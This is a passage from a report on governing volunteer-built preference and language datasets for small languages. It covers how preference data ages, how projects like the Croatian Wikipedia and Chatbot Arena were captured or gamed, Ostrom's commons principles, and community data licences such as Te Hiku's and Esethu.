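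Rules work better against obvious cases. Since August 2025, administrators of English Wikipedia have been able to delete an article without the usual discussion if it contains clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as a chatbot's reply to the user or references to books that don't exist. This requires enough administrators to check articles, and the Greenlandic Wikipedia had only one. A small project can more easily ask contributors how they made each item and store the answer with it. Wikipedia's translation tool adds such a label automatically, which allowed the Swahili audit to identify the tool's output.

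AI can also help a small group clean up. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model suggested one-line descriptions of articles and editors decided whether to publish them. In six weeks, 256 editors published 2,125 of the suggestions, and the more experienced editors were better at choosing good ones. Such a tool saves writing time, but editors still have to know what a good description looks like.

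Old data takes less time to check as models improve, so a project that has been inactive for two years may be easier to repair than it was when it stopped. In the earlier Hausa example, a model with 70% accuracy disagreed with the speaker on about 1,700 of 5,000 comparisons, including 350 of the speaker's 500 mistakes. A model with 90% accuracy would disagree on only 900, including 450 of the mistakes, if its errors were still independent of the speaker's. At three to four minutes each, a second speaker could review those 900 in 45 to 60 hours.

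### Why preference data ages

Preference data can lose value even if every judgment in it is right. Suppose that in 2026 Zulu volunteers compare answers from a model that often gets noun agreement wrong, and they usually choose the more grammatical answer. By 2027 the developer's new model rarely makes that mistake, but its answers are too blunt for people who have just lost a relative. The old judgments contain little information about bluntness, because the volunteers made most of them on the basis of grammar.

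A reward model also learns least from choices it already rated as likely, because each adjustment is scaled by 1 minus the probability the model gave the winning answer. If volunteers pick a grammatical answer that the model gave a 95% chance of winning, the scaling factor is 0.05. The factor is ten times as large, 0.5, when two fluent answers differ only in tone and the model gave each a 50% chance.

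Old comparisons can also train a reward model to favor the wrong thing. If the 2026 model often broke off halfway, volunteers would usually have chosen the complete answers, which are longer, and the reward model might learn that longer is better. Once every answer is complete, it would still reward length, and training would make the answers more long-winded. Fresh judgments correct this as soon as volunteers start choosing the shorter answer. Direct preference optimization has a related weakness. If the current model would hardly ever write either recorded answer, it is hard to predict how training on them will change the answers it does write.

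Judgments of the current model's own answers avoid most of these problems because they concern mistakes it still makes. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes collecting human preferences in weekly batches. As the model improved, its answers became less like those the reward model had learned from, so Meta gathered new comparisons using the latest version before each further round of training.

Older comparisons, and comparisons of other models' answers, still have some value. CARE's ratings helped four models, although most of the rated answers were probably not the trained model's own. The ratings were about culture, and a wrong explanation of a proverb remains wrong whichever model wrote it. Comparisons about grammar probably lose value faster. Votes on the garbled sentences that Llama 3.1 8B wrote in *AfriGuard* would be of little help to a developer working on a model as fluent as GPT-5.6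 Luna.

### How often to collect new judgments

A volunteer project has no need to match Meta's weekly schedule, which suited a company retraining one model again and again. It needs fresh judgments when developers are preparing a new model for its language. If a dataset loses a share d of its usefulness each year, keeping it as useful as V fresh comparisons requires

d × V new comparisons a year

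The right value of d for Zulu is unknown and depends on how quickly models improve in the language. If d is 50%, a set of 5,000 comparisons needs 2,500 new ones a year. Having three people judge a tenth of them and one person judge the rest takes 3,000 judgments. If d is 90%, the set needs 4,500 new comparisons and 5,400 judgments a year.

The ten regulars described earlier would make 6,000 judgments a year, enough in both cases. Building the first 5,000 comparisons therefore takes about as much work as keeping them current for one or two years. Keeping the ten regulars is the difficult part, since even English Wikipedia lost active editors for years after 2007. If everyone left and d were 50%, the set would be worth 625 fresh comparisons after three years.

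An annual round fits this arithmetic, provided that the volunteers judge the models that developers are likely to adapt for Zulu. These would be models such as the best small ones that anyone can download, rather than a better-known commercial chatbot.

### What lasts longest

Some of the material that volunteers produce along the way stays useful much longer than their votes.

| Data | Main reason it ages | Upkeep |
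|---|---|---|
| Requests | Events, prices and technology change | Add new ones each year |
| Written principles | Customs and opinions change | Review every few years |
| Test questions | Models train on the published answers, or the questions become too easy | Keep some private and replace the easy ones |
| Instruction data | Facts change, and models learn to write better answers | Correct or rewrite |
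| Preference data | Models stop making the mistakes that people judged | Collect new judgments each year |

A request for help with a condolence letter will still make sense in ten years, and developers can use it to test any model. Written principles also last because they aren't tied to particular models. If speakers agree that an assistant should address an elder formally unless invited to do otherwise, human raters and AI judges can apply that principle to any model they assess. Organizers can start collecting such principles by asking volunteers to give a short reason for some of their votes, since a reason like "B sounds like scolding" remains useful after both models are gone, unlike a vote alone.

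Test questions about proverbs or grammar also remain useful for a long time, but only if their answers stay out of training data. A Zulu project might publish half of its questions so that anyone can inspect them, and keep the other half private for testing new models. When a preference comparison is too old to be much use for training, a developer can still use it to test whether an AI judge chooses the answer that Zulu speakers chose.

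## How insiders, sponsors and states can take control

A shared project is captured when a faction, sponsor, company or state takes control of it and uses it for its own ends. The bad Scots articles resulted from neglect, not capture, because nobody stopped fluent speakers from fixing them. Capture also differs from bias, since volunteers can share a prejudice while anyone who disagrees remains free to argue, edit and stand for election. In a captured project, the people in charge remove objectors or change the rules. Political economists make much the same distinction between corruption, in which a firm gets an official to apply a law in its favour, and state capture, in which the firm gets to write the law.

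Anyone trying to take control of a Zulu preference dataset would want to control its guidelines on what counts as a good answer, its criteria for who may vote and its method of combining votes. Rewriting one line of the guidelines could change more labels than a year of dishonest voting.

### The Croatian Wikipedia

From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators (volunteers who can delete pages and block other users) controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and used it to spread far-right accounts of history. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's 2021 assessment, which describes the administrators as "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". One article was about Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran during the Second World War. The English,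 German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave denialists' much lower death counts the same weight as historians' figures.

Croatian is one of several national standards of a language that many linguists call Serbo-Croatian. Wikipedia has separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions, plus a Serbo-Croatian one for speakers of all the standards. In its assessment, the Foundation partly blamed this split for giving nationalists an edition of their own. But Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) point out in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* that Serbian and Bosnian nationalists had editions too. All four editions contained some nationalist bias, but one group took over decisions, disputes and the discipline of administrators only in the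 Croatian edition. To find out why, the researchers interviewed 15 people, including five who had worked on the Croatian edition and four who had worked on the Serbian.

| Edition | Active editors (monthly average since 2016) | Devices used for reading (monthly average since 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million |

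The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were probably not worth capturing, because Bosnian had a small audience and Serbo-Croatian attracted editors who were tired of national quarrels. The Croatian and Serbian editions were about equally tempting targets, but their communities chose leaders differently.

A founder of the Serbian edition recalled making people administrators after one month of editing and bureaucrats, who can appoint administrators, after two. The founders of the Croatian edition gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and for a time their successors had practically only one active bureaucrat. Another administrator moved decisions to private channels on Discord and Telegram and gave positions to friends. Two of them became checkusers, who can see the technical data that exposes fake accounts, and one later fabricated such data. The group also used fake accounts to win elections.

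Croatian Wikipedia had no procedure for removing an administrator and no agreed policy on blocking. The group could therefore block critics who complained of far-right bias by accusing them of hate speech, and delete edits on LGBT topics over points of style. Serbian Wikipedia let editors vote to remove administrators if they had an account at least three months old and some recent edits. Its editors were about evenly divided between liberals and the right, so neither side could easily appoint only its friends as administrators. It also had a well-organized local non-profit, Wikimedia Serbia, which brought in newcomers and outside attention.

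The interviews took place in English, mostly with people who opposed the old Croatian leadership, and two of its former administrators did not reply to Kharazian and colleagues. The Serbian edition's founder may also remember being more open than he or she was. Serbian has more speakers, and comparing one captured edition with one that escaped capture cannot show which difference mattered most. But the same methods appear on other editions. On the Azerbaijani Wikipedia, editors complained of abusive blocks, fake accounts, decisions made on WhatsApp and revisionist articles about the Armenian genocide. Editors have reported similar arrangements on the Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions.

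Whoever decides which of a dataset's accounts are spam has a role like a checkuser's. A faction in that role could dismiss its opponents as careless, and the statistics might appear to support it, because Dawid–Skene will rate honest opponents as unreliable once the faction makes up most of the regular voters.

### Leaders who stay

Early leaders tend to keep their positions even when nobody plans it. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy": as an organization grows, a small group comes to monopolize power, and that group's interests drift away from the members'. Shaw and Hill tested this in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014) on 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, using every edit from 2004 to April 2010.

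The odds that a wiki would appoint a new administrator in a given week fell as it grew. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of contributors multiplied the odds by 0.81. If the logarithm is the natural one, a wiki that grows from 20 contributors to 400 gains three units, and

0.81³ ≈ 0.53

so the odds fall by nearly half. Growth of 1% in the number of accounts also went with 3% more administrative work by administrators and 5% more cases in which they undid experienced editors' contributions, after Shaw and Hill allowed for the total amount of each kind of activity. The last result is the most troubling because experienced editors usually know the rules.

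These are averages, and some wikis were much more democratic than others. Entrenchment leaves a project dependent on the good character of a few people, but entrenched leaders are not necessarily bad. A large wiki may already have enough administrators, and perhaps nobody else wants the job.

Ten regulars could keep a Zulu dataset current, but they would hold most of the power over it. If three of them coordinated their votes and the website assigned three regulars at random to each comparison, the faction would have a majority on 18% of comparisons. A faction of five would have a majority on half.

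### Companies that volunteers judge

An arena's rules can greatly benefit the companies whose models it ranks. The best-known arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of its votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google ten between January and March 2025. A company could see the scores and release only the version that did best.

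Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, a competitor of these companies. They disclose this and say they began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer votes than proprietary ones.

Choosing the best of several scores flatters a model even if all the versions are equally good. On the arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If a model collects n votes against equally strong opponents, with no ties, luck gives its score a standard deviation of about

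s ≈ 347/√n

On average, the best of 10 equal versions will score 1.54s too high, and the best of 50 will score 2.25s too high. With 3,000 votes per version, s is 6.3 points, so a company that tested 50 versions would gain about 14 points. This is close to the 11 points that LMArena calculated for the same case in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 for 20 in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary, and this seems right.

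But luck is only part of the advantage. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, and two different versions of another, which scored 1097 and 1059. Four models ranked between the identical copies and nine between the different versions. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the first gap could easily be chance, and the second might be too. But versions do differ, and if voters truly prefer one, new votes after release will not remove its advantage. LMArena considers it good to help companies find their best model, but whether it is good depends on what voters reward, and the French votes suggest that they may reward bold text.

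The arena also gives companies data, since each one sees the requests that visitors send to its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Fully open-source models, whose makers also publish other parts such as the training data, received another 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, not under 9%. That is close to Singh and colleagues' combined figure of 38.6% for open-weight and open-source models.

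Access to arena requests probably helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena notes that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. The added arena data also did little to improve performance on other tasks, so the gain may mostly reflect a better fit to what arena visitors ask.

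Whether the big companies received special treatment is still in dispute. Singh and colleagues found that no academic laboratory tested private models during the months they observed, and concluded that only some providers knew private testing was possible. LMArena answers that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Even if the rule applied equally, a company with 27 versions to test benefits more than a university with one.

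Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customized to appeal to voters. The operator said Meta should have made this clearer, and said it was changing its own policies as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies or their fans can also try to vote repeatedly for a model whose style they recognize.

Arena has adopted some of the critics' recommendations. Under the rules of 30 April 2026, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a privately tested model keeps a "preliminary" score until it has collected enough new votes after release. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, which addresses a complaint by Singh and colleagues that it had quietly dropped 205 models while officially listing 47. It has also logged changes to its methods since July 2025. But companies can still test several versions and receive the results in private, with no fixed limit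 on the number of versions. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish a limit, such as three at a time, and to release every score.

The arena has become a large business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that it reached $100 million in annualized revenue in June 2026 by selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena therefore takes money from some of the companies whose models its volunteers judge. There is no evidence that payment has changed anyone's ranking, and Arena would have little to sell if people stopped believing its results. A Zulu arena could avoid this conflict of interest by taking no money from the companies it ranks, though it might then struggle to pay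 for the models.

### Sponsors

A sponsor can control a project without winning an election, because it usually chooses the task before volunteers arrive. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. Some projects were centralized and led by companies, while others were decentralized grassroots groups. Across the projects, a small, selected group tended to do the early work, and broader participation came later. People who join later can improve what exists, but others have already decided what to build and in which languages.

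Grassroots projects also rely on sponsors. BigScience, which built the language model BLOOM, had over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries. Hugging Face coordinated it, and the French state subsidized its use of a supercomputer. The interview study has four authors, one of whom works at Hugging Face. This gives him inside knowledge and may give him a kinder view of corporate sponsors.

BigCode, a collaboration on models that write computer code, handles the risk of sponsor control better than most. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), Hugging Face and ServiceNow Research provide the computing power, and Hugging Face also hosts the data and models. Community working groups make the technical decisions, and the project releases its results under permissive licences. The sponsors could still end the work by withdrawing the computing power, but they could not take back what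 the community has already published.

Duolingo's volunteers had no such protection when the company, which owned the platform, ended their programme and paused the Welsh course. Duolingo was open about being a business, so this was not a takeover of a commons. But a similar decision would have the same effect on a Zulu dataset if the sponsor controlled both the website and the only full copy of the votes. Aya's volunteers also worked to a sponsor's plan and timetable, but their data is openly licensed, so it does not depend on Cohere's continued interest.

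A project can limit this power by signing a written agreement before it starts. The agreement would need to cover who owns the web address, how much notice a sponsor must give before closing the site, and who keeps the list of volunteers. A community that loses the list has to recruit its volunteers again.

### States

Public money has sustained several projects, including compar:IA and the Catalan recordings on Common Voice, and the government may be the only funder with a lasting interest in a small language. But a state can also threaten volunteers, and unlike a company, it can do so even if it doesn't fund their project.

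The clearest case comes from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned some of that edition's administrators from all Wikimedia sites, citing "infiltration concerns". Kharazian and colleagues summarize press reports that the administrators had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint, meddled in elections and harassed other volunteers, in one case to the point of physical assault. It is unclear how far the Chinese government directed them, if at all. The government had blocked the Chinese edition in 2015 and every edition in 2019. Such a block makes it easier to capture an edition because it drives away ordinary volunteers and leaves fewer people to vote in its elections.

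The Foundation could act because it is based in the United States, out of the Chinese government's reach. A project whose servers, staff and funding are all in one country has nobody outside that country's reach who could do the same. But it can keep a copy of the data abroad and avoid collecting names.

States also influence which varieties of a language get data, usually without threatening anyone. Denmark's government can sign an agreement to join compar:IA for Danish, but Breton speakers would depend on the French state to act for them. Minorities can also lose out within a language edition. One Croatian editor told Kharazian and colleagues that an article about the country's minority languages would have been "impossible" under the old administrators, but the new ones welcomed it.

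### Are small languages more exposed?

Small communities are easier to take over. In a Zulu project with 40 voting members, 21 friendly or fake accounts are enough to win any election. Outsiders are also less likely to notice, because very few people outside the Zulu-speaking community could tell whether new guidelines on politeness favoured one region or generation. Even on Croatian Wikipedia, which had 181 active editors, millions of readers and critical coverage in the national press, the group kept control for about a decade.

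Scores in a small arena are easier to game, too. At 385 votes per version, s is 17.7 points, so the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would score about 27 points too high on average. That exceeds the margin of error of 10 to 20 points for the main contenders in the Basque arena.

Being unimportant now may not protect a dataset from capture later. Unimportance may have protected the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, which had a quarter as many active editors as the Croatian one and were not captured. But propagandists value a Wikipedia edition because people read it, while preference data can matter even though hardly anyone reads it. If a popular chatbot learns how to respond politely in Zulu from the only Zulu dataset, 40 contributors could influence what millions of people see. The risk should therefore rise as developers start using the data, which may happen well after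 the volunteers have settled into informal habits.

### Outside appeal, elections, logs and the right to leave

Appeals to outsiders eventually worked for the Croatian Wikipedia, but very slowly. Editors from any edition can raise a complaint on a shared discussion site, and Croatian editors did so repeatedly. The Signpost (2021) quotes an assessment in which the Foundation called the result an "evident failure" and found no adequate alternative route. By 2020 the wider volunteer community had removed many of the administrators, and the worst offenders received bans. The Azerbaijani complaint led to the removal of one administrator in 2019, but a volunteer who handled it acknowledged that the deeper problems remained.

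An appeal body needs the power to act and a member who can read the language. A Zulu project could name two or three people in advance, such as a university linguist and a speaker from a neighbouring country, and give them the account permissions to suspend an administrator.

Regular elections address the problem Shaw and Hill found, because a project that must refill its posts each year cannot simply stop appointing people. Strict term limits are riskier in a small language, where the coordinator who must step down may be the only person able to do the job. A yearly vote of confidence is a better fit, provided that only people who have contributed for some months can take part. It still does not help if nobody is willing to stand against a friend.

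Published logs make abuse easier to prove, but they don't stop it. Wikipedia recorded every edit to the Jasenovac article, but the decisions behind those edits were made on Discord. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is a good example of a public log. It lists new models by date and explains changes to scores, but Singh and colleagues still had to collect votes from the site themselves to find Meta's private versions. A Zulu project should log who changed the guidelines, whom it removed and why, and ask its appeal body to read the log from time to time.

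As a last resort, members can copy the data and start again elsewhere. Some people who tired of the nationalism on the Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions did something similar by moving to the Serbo-Croatian one. They found a calmer place to work, but the Croatian group kept the name, and the Serbo-Croatian edition had few Croatian readers, partly because search engines favour the national editions. Copied datasets may also struggle to attract users. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of the models on Hugging Face get 99% of the downloads, and if dataset downloads are anywhere near as concentrated, most developers will keep using the version they already know.

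Leaving also splits the volunteers. If five of ten regulars go, each side is left with 3,000 judgments a year. That is barely enough to maintain a set of 5,000 comparisons that loses half its usefulness annually, and a side that lost one more regular would fall short. The right to leave is probably most useful as a threat, because it gives leaders a reason to compromise before anyone goes. The threat is believable only if members can download the individual votes, not just the merged labels the leaders have approved.

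## Rules and licences for a shared language dataset

Elections and public logs make a takeover harder, but a project also needs everyday rules on who may take part, what happens to careless work and who may use the results. Much of the research on such rules builds on Elinor Ostrom's studies of fishers and farmers. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she proposed eight design principles that long-lasting commons seemed to share.

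*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies of the principles, most of them about forests, irrigation systems or fisheries. The studies' support for the principles averaged 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The review also recorded which principles were present in 77 individual cases and whether each community had managed its resource successfully. The table gives the success rates, with three of the principles split into two parts. Totals vary because many cases lacked information on some principles. The last column applies each principle to a preference dataset.

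| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent | In a preference dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | Separate rules for judging, voting on policy and downloading |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | A list of what the dataset includes |
| 2a. Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | Guidelines in the language and tasks that work on a phone |
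| 2b. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | Credit and free model access for contributors |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | Members vote on the guidelines |
| 4a. Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | Test items, repeated comparisons and download records |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | Members elect and can remove reviewers |
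| 5. Penalties start small and increase | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | A message first, then a pause, then removal |
| 6. Disputes have a quick, cheap hearing | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | A small panel of members |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | The same promise in writing from sponsors and hosts |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers of government | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | Local groups within a wider language network |

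Communities managed shared resources much better when monitors answered to the users. Cox and colleagues describe two guarded forests in Nepal. In Jylachitti, households paid and supervised the guards. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and overuse was becoming a problem by the end of the study. A Zulu project could let its members choose the people who review votes, even if a university pays those reviewers.

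The evidence is weakest for layers of government, where chance could explain the difference. None of the cases were experiments, and Cox and colleagues relied on the original researchers' judgments of what was present and what had succeeded. Cause and effect can also be reversed. A study of 95 forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards after the damage had begun.

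The nine purely theoretical studies were much more critical, averaging 2.33. Some critics objected that powerful locals can ignore a written rule, as happened on the Croatian Wikipedia. Others argued that penalties are unnecessary where social ties are strong, citing villagers in Zimbabwe who preferred to talk until they agreed. The same could well be true of 15 Zulu volunteers who all know each other, but talking until everyone agrees is less likely to work for 200 people who have met only through a website.

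### Where a dataset differs from a fishery

People who overfish a shared fishery suffer the consequences themselves, whereas a preference dataset is built by volunteers and used by developers. The heaviest user may be a company that has contributed nothing, so benefits cannot match contributions in the way Ostrom described. Copying the data doesn't use it up, but the company's free riding still harms the volunteers' sense of fairness, and perhaps recruitment.

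Distance makes monitoring harder too. Irrigators in one part of Peru water their fields section by section, so neighbours can easily see if anyone takes too much. A Zulu project can let contributors check its voters in a similar way by publishing each vote under a contributor's code. But it can't watch a company train a model on another continent, and the finished model doesn't come with a list of its training data.

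In a 2003 paper, Charlotte Hess and Ostrom divided a knowledge commons into facilities, artifacts and ideas, which helps show what a project can control. The facilities here are the website and the volunteers' time. They have limited capacity, and organizers can refuse people access, so Ostrom's principles fit them well. The artifacts are the files of votes, which organizers can withhold only until someone shares a copy outside the project. Nobody can own the ideas, which include what Zulu speakers consider polite.

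Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg adapted Ostrom's approach further in *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014). People have to produce knowledge before they can share it, which isn't true of fish, so the rules for a knowledge commons have to encourage people to contribute as well as restrain people who take. The rules also shape the resource. If a Zulu project's guidelines tell volunteers to ignore tone, its dataset will contain little information about tone.

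Technical measures can help trace copied files. Suppose a project picks 20 of its 5,000 comparisons and, for each downloader, either leaves the two answers in their usual order or swaps them and adjusts the label to match. The data means exactly the same, but there are

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

possible patterns, enough to give every downloader a different one. If a copy turns up on another website, the pattern shows whose it was. Someone who reshuffled all the answers before posting them would erase this evidence, and the method cannot detect a model trained on the data.

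### The CARE principles

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organizations, published the CARE principles in 2019: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over its use. People who work with the data should explain how it supports those communities, and put the communities' rights and wellbeing first from collection to reuse.

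CARE complements FAIR, an earlier set of principles under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A public Zulu dataset with good documentation could satisfy FAIR even if no Zulu speaker had agreed to its release. Under CARE, it also matters who decided to release the data and who gains from it.

Authority to control is the hardest CARE principle to apply to Zulu. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that created one of the best-known community licences, is led by iwi, or tribes, which have their own ways of making decisions. Forty Zulu volunteers have no mandate from more than ten million other speakers. They can fairly claim authority over their own votes, but not over the Zulu language. CARE is a statement of principles rather than a contract, so a project needs a licence or some other agreement to hold a company to it.

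### What a licence can enforce

Okorie and Omino (2025) explain in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that a licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Its force therefore depends on the rights that exist in the data. Copyright probably protects the longer requests and explanations that volunteers write. It may not protect a bare record of a vote for B over A, which is closer to a fact, though some countries protect databases separately. A contract can also cover the votes, but it binds only the people who accepted it, so a company that finds the file on someone else's website may have no obligations to the project.

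Countries differ on whether a developer needs permission to train on copyrighted text. The terms of use for the models that generated the answers can further limit how a dataset is used, as they do for compar:IA.

| Licence or terms | Who may use the data or tools | Main conditions | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Anyone, for anything | None | None, since the owner gives up its rights |
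| Apache 2.0 | Anyone, for anything | Keep notices and mark changes when passing on copies | Copyright claims against people who redistribute |
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Users who accept Te Hiku's terms | Bans some uses, including surveillance | Control of access, and contract |
| Nwulite Obodo licence | Anyone, on terms that depend on the user's location and level of development | Some users must share benefits | Copyright or contract |
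| Esethu licence | Researchers, and companies with a commercial agreement | Non-African companies pay a fee | Copyright and the commercial contract |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Account holders who accept the provider's licence | Set mostly by the provider | Refusing requests and closing accounts |

The conditions of the Apache 2.0 licence apply when someone passes on the licensed material, so a company that trains a model on Aya's data and never republishes the data will usually not even have to credit the volunteers.

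Common Voice uses CC0, which has no conditions, but Mozilla keeps some influence over the dataset by controlling the official downloads. Mozilla told volunteers in 2025 that existing recordings would stay under CC0. According to Mozilla Foundation, the official downloads have been available only through the Mozilla Data Collective since October 2025, and users need an account there. Mozilla records who downloads the data partly to help people who later want their recordings removed, according to Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Mozilla Common Voice Dataset*. Mozilla has no such record for older copies already in circulation.

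### Te Hiku's guardianship

*Kaitiakitanga* is the Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku Media says that under the licence for its transcription tool, Kaituhi, people remain the guardians of the recordings they upload, and nobody may use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* adds that the licence bans discrimination and surveillance, and that Te Hiku's models use only material whose contributors gave full consent. Te Hiku's archive includes about 1,000 hours of Māori speech, recorded over more than 30 years.

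Te Hiku's decision to keep control grew out of the suppression of Māori under colonial rule. McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty* quotes Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku, who objected to letting outsiders "turn around and sell it back to us". Te Hiku built its own speech recognition system instead. Cleary's *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (2024) cites a *Time* report that the system was 92% accurate and outperformed similar attempts by large technology companies.

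Te Hiku's tight control over its data did not put volunteers off. *MIT Technology Review* reported that in 2018 about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of labelled speech for Te Hiku in ten days. That is about seven minutes each, more than twice the average on Common Voice. These figures suggest that a trusted local organization can recruit volunteers without promising open data, but they don't show that restrictions attract people, because the two campaigns were very different.

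The licence cannot stop companies from finding Māori speech elsewhere. Keeping the archive private denied OpenAI the best recordings, but the company still trained its Whisper speech model on web audio that included Māori. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* points readers to a critique that calls this colonization.

Te Hiku could also wait for its own tools because it had engineers and public money. New Zealand's government funded Te Hiku's language platform, Papa Reo, as a seven-year programme, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. If a Zulu group with neither engineers nor public money withheld its votes, it might end up with no model that used them.

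### Different terms for different users

Okorie and Omino argue that standard open licences are unfair because they treat unequal users the same. A translator with a slow connection has the same right to download a Setswana dataset as a company with a data centre, but only the company can train a large model on it. In 2024, Okorie and Omino developed the Nwulite Obodo licence with African dataset creators and other legal scholars. Its conditions vary with the user's location and level of development, and can include a duty to share benefits.

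The evidence is mainly a literature review, case studies and short stories based on real experiences. It makes the unfairness easy to understand but doesn't measure how much companies gain from African datasets. In 2025 Mozilla named the licence as an option it would offer Common Voice communities, which suggests some demand for it.

A dataset can go unreleased because no suitable licence exists. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a language of Namibia and Angola, with English translations. The creators did not release the dataset because they could find no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had produced it.

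Lelapa AI, a South African company, developed the Esethu licence with the speech-data company Way With Words and tried it on ten hours of Xhosa speech from eight paid readers. Researchers can use the recordings freely if they credit the source and share any adapted version on the same terms. Businesses need a separate agreement. African businesses pay no fee, and the fees from other businesses must go towards more recordings in Xhosa or another African language.

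Deciding which businesses are African was difficult. Rajab and colleagues counted companies registered and headquartered in Africa, plus companies operating elsewhere whose largest shareholding is African. Under these tests, a Lagos start-up that registered in the United States to raise money could owe a fee if an American fund held the largest stake. A multinational's Kenyan subsidiary might owe nothing, unless the contract also applied the tests to its parent company.

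The framework's promise of growth rests on a projection in which the ten hours become 893 within a year. Monthly revenue starts at 1% of the cost of creating the dataset and grows by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months that comes to

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16.1%

of the original cost. At the same cost per hour, this would pay for about 1.6 more hours of speech. Reaching 893 hours would take far more income or far cheaper recording than those inputs imply, and Rajab and colleagues report no actual sales. Requiring companies to fund more data is a good idea, but a community should not budget for this kind of growth.

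### The Mozilla Data Collective

The Mozilla Data Collective grew out of Common Voice. As generative AI spread, Common Voice's communities disagreed about what should happen to their data. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026) reports that some still preferred full openness, while others wanted more control, transparency about how companies used the data, or payment. On the new platform, each provider chooses its own licence and can require people to explain who they are and what they want the data for before it approves a download.

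The platform had over 300 datasets in 286 languages when an early version opened in September 2025, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025). By May 2026, Mozilla Foundation (2026) counted more than 600 datasets from over 190 organizations. The platform is now a British company, and the foundation has committed up to $10 million to it. Providers keep all of any fee they charge, and buyers pay the platform another 5%.

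Paid datasets became available on 30 July 2026, with Karya among the first providers. The data company Pangeanic (2026) joined at the same time, but the next day it was still preparing its first listings. The platform has thousands of users, but it is too early to tell how much money communities will receive from paid datasets.

The founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told Cullen (2026, *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*) that the company had turned down work that would have broken its rules on paying data workers or dealing with communities. Lewis-Jong also acknowledged that its legal and technical checks could not guarantee "a zero chance of bad actors". Such a platform makes honest companies easier to deal with and puts more obstacles in the way of dishonest ones, but it cannot stop them all.

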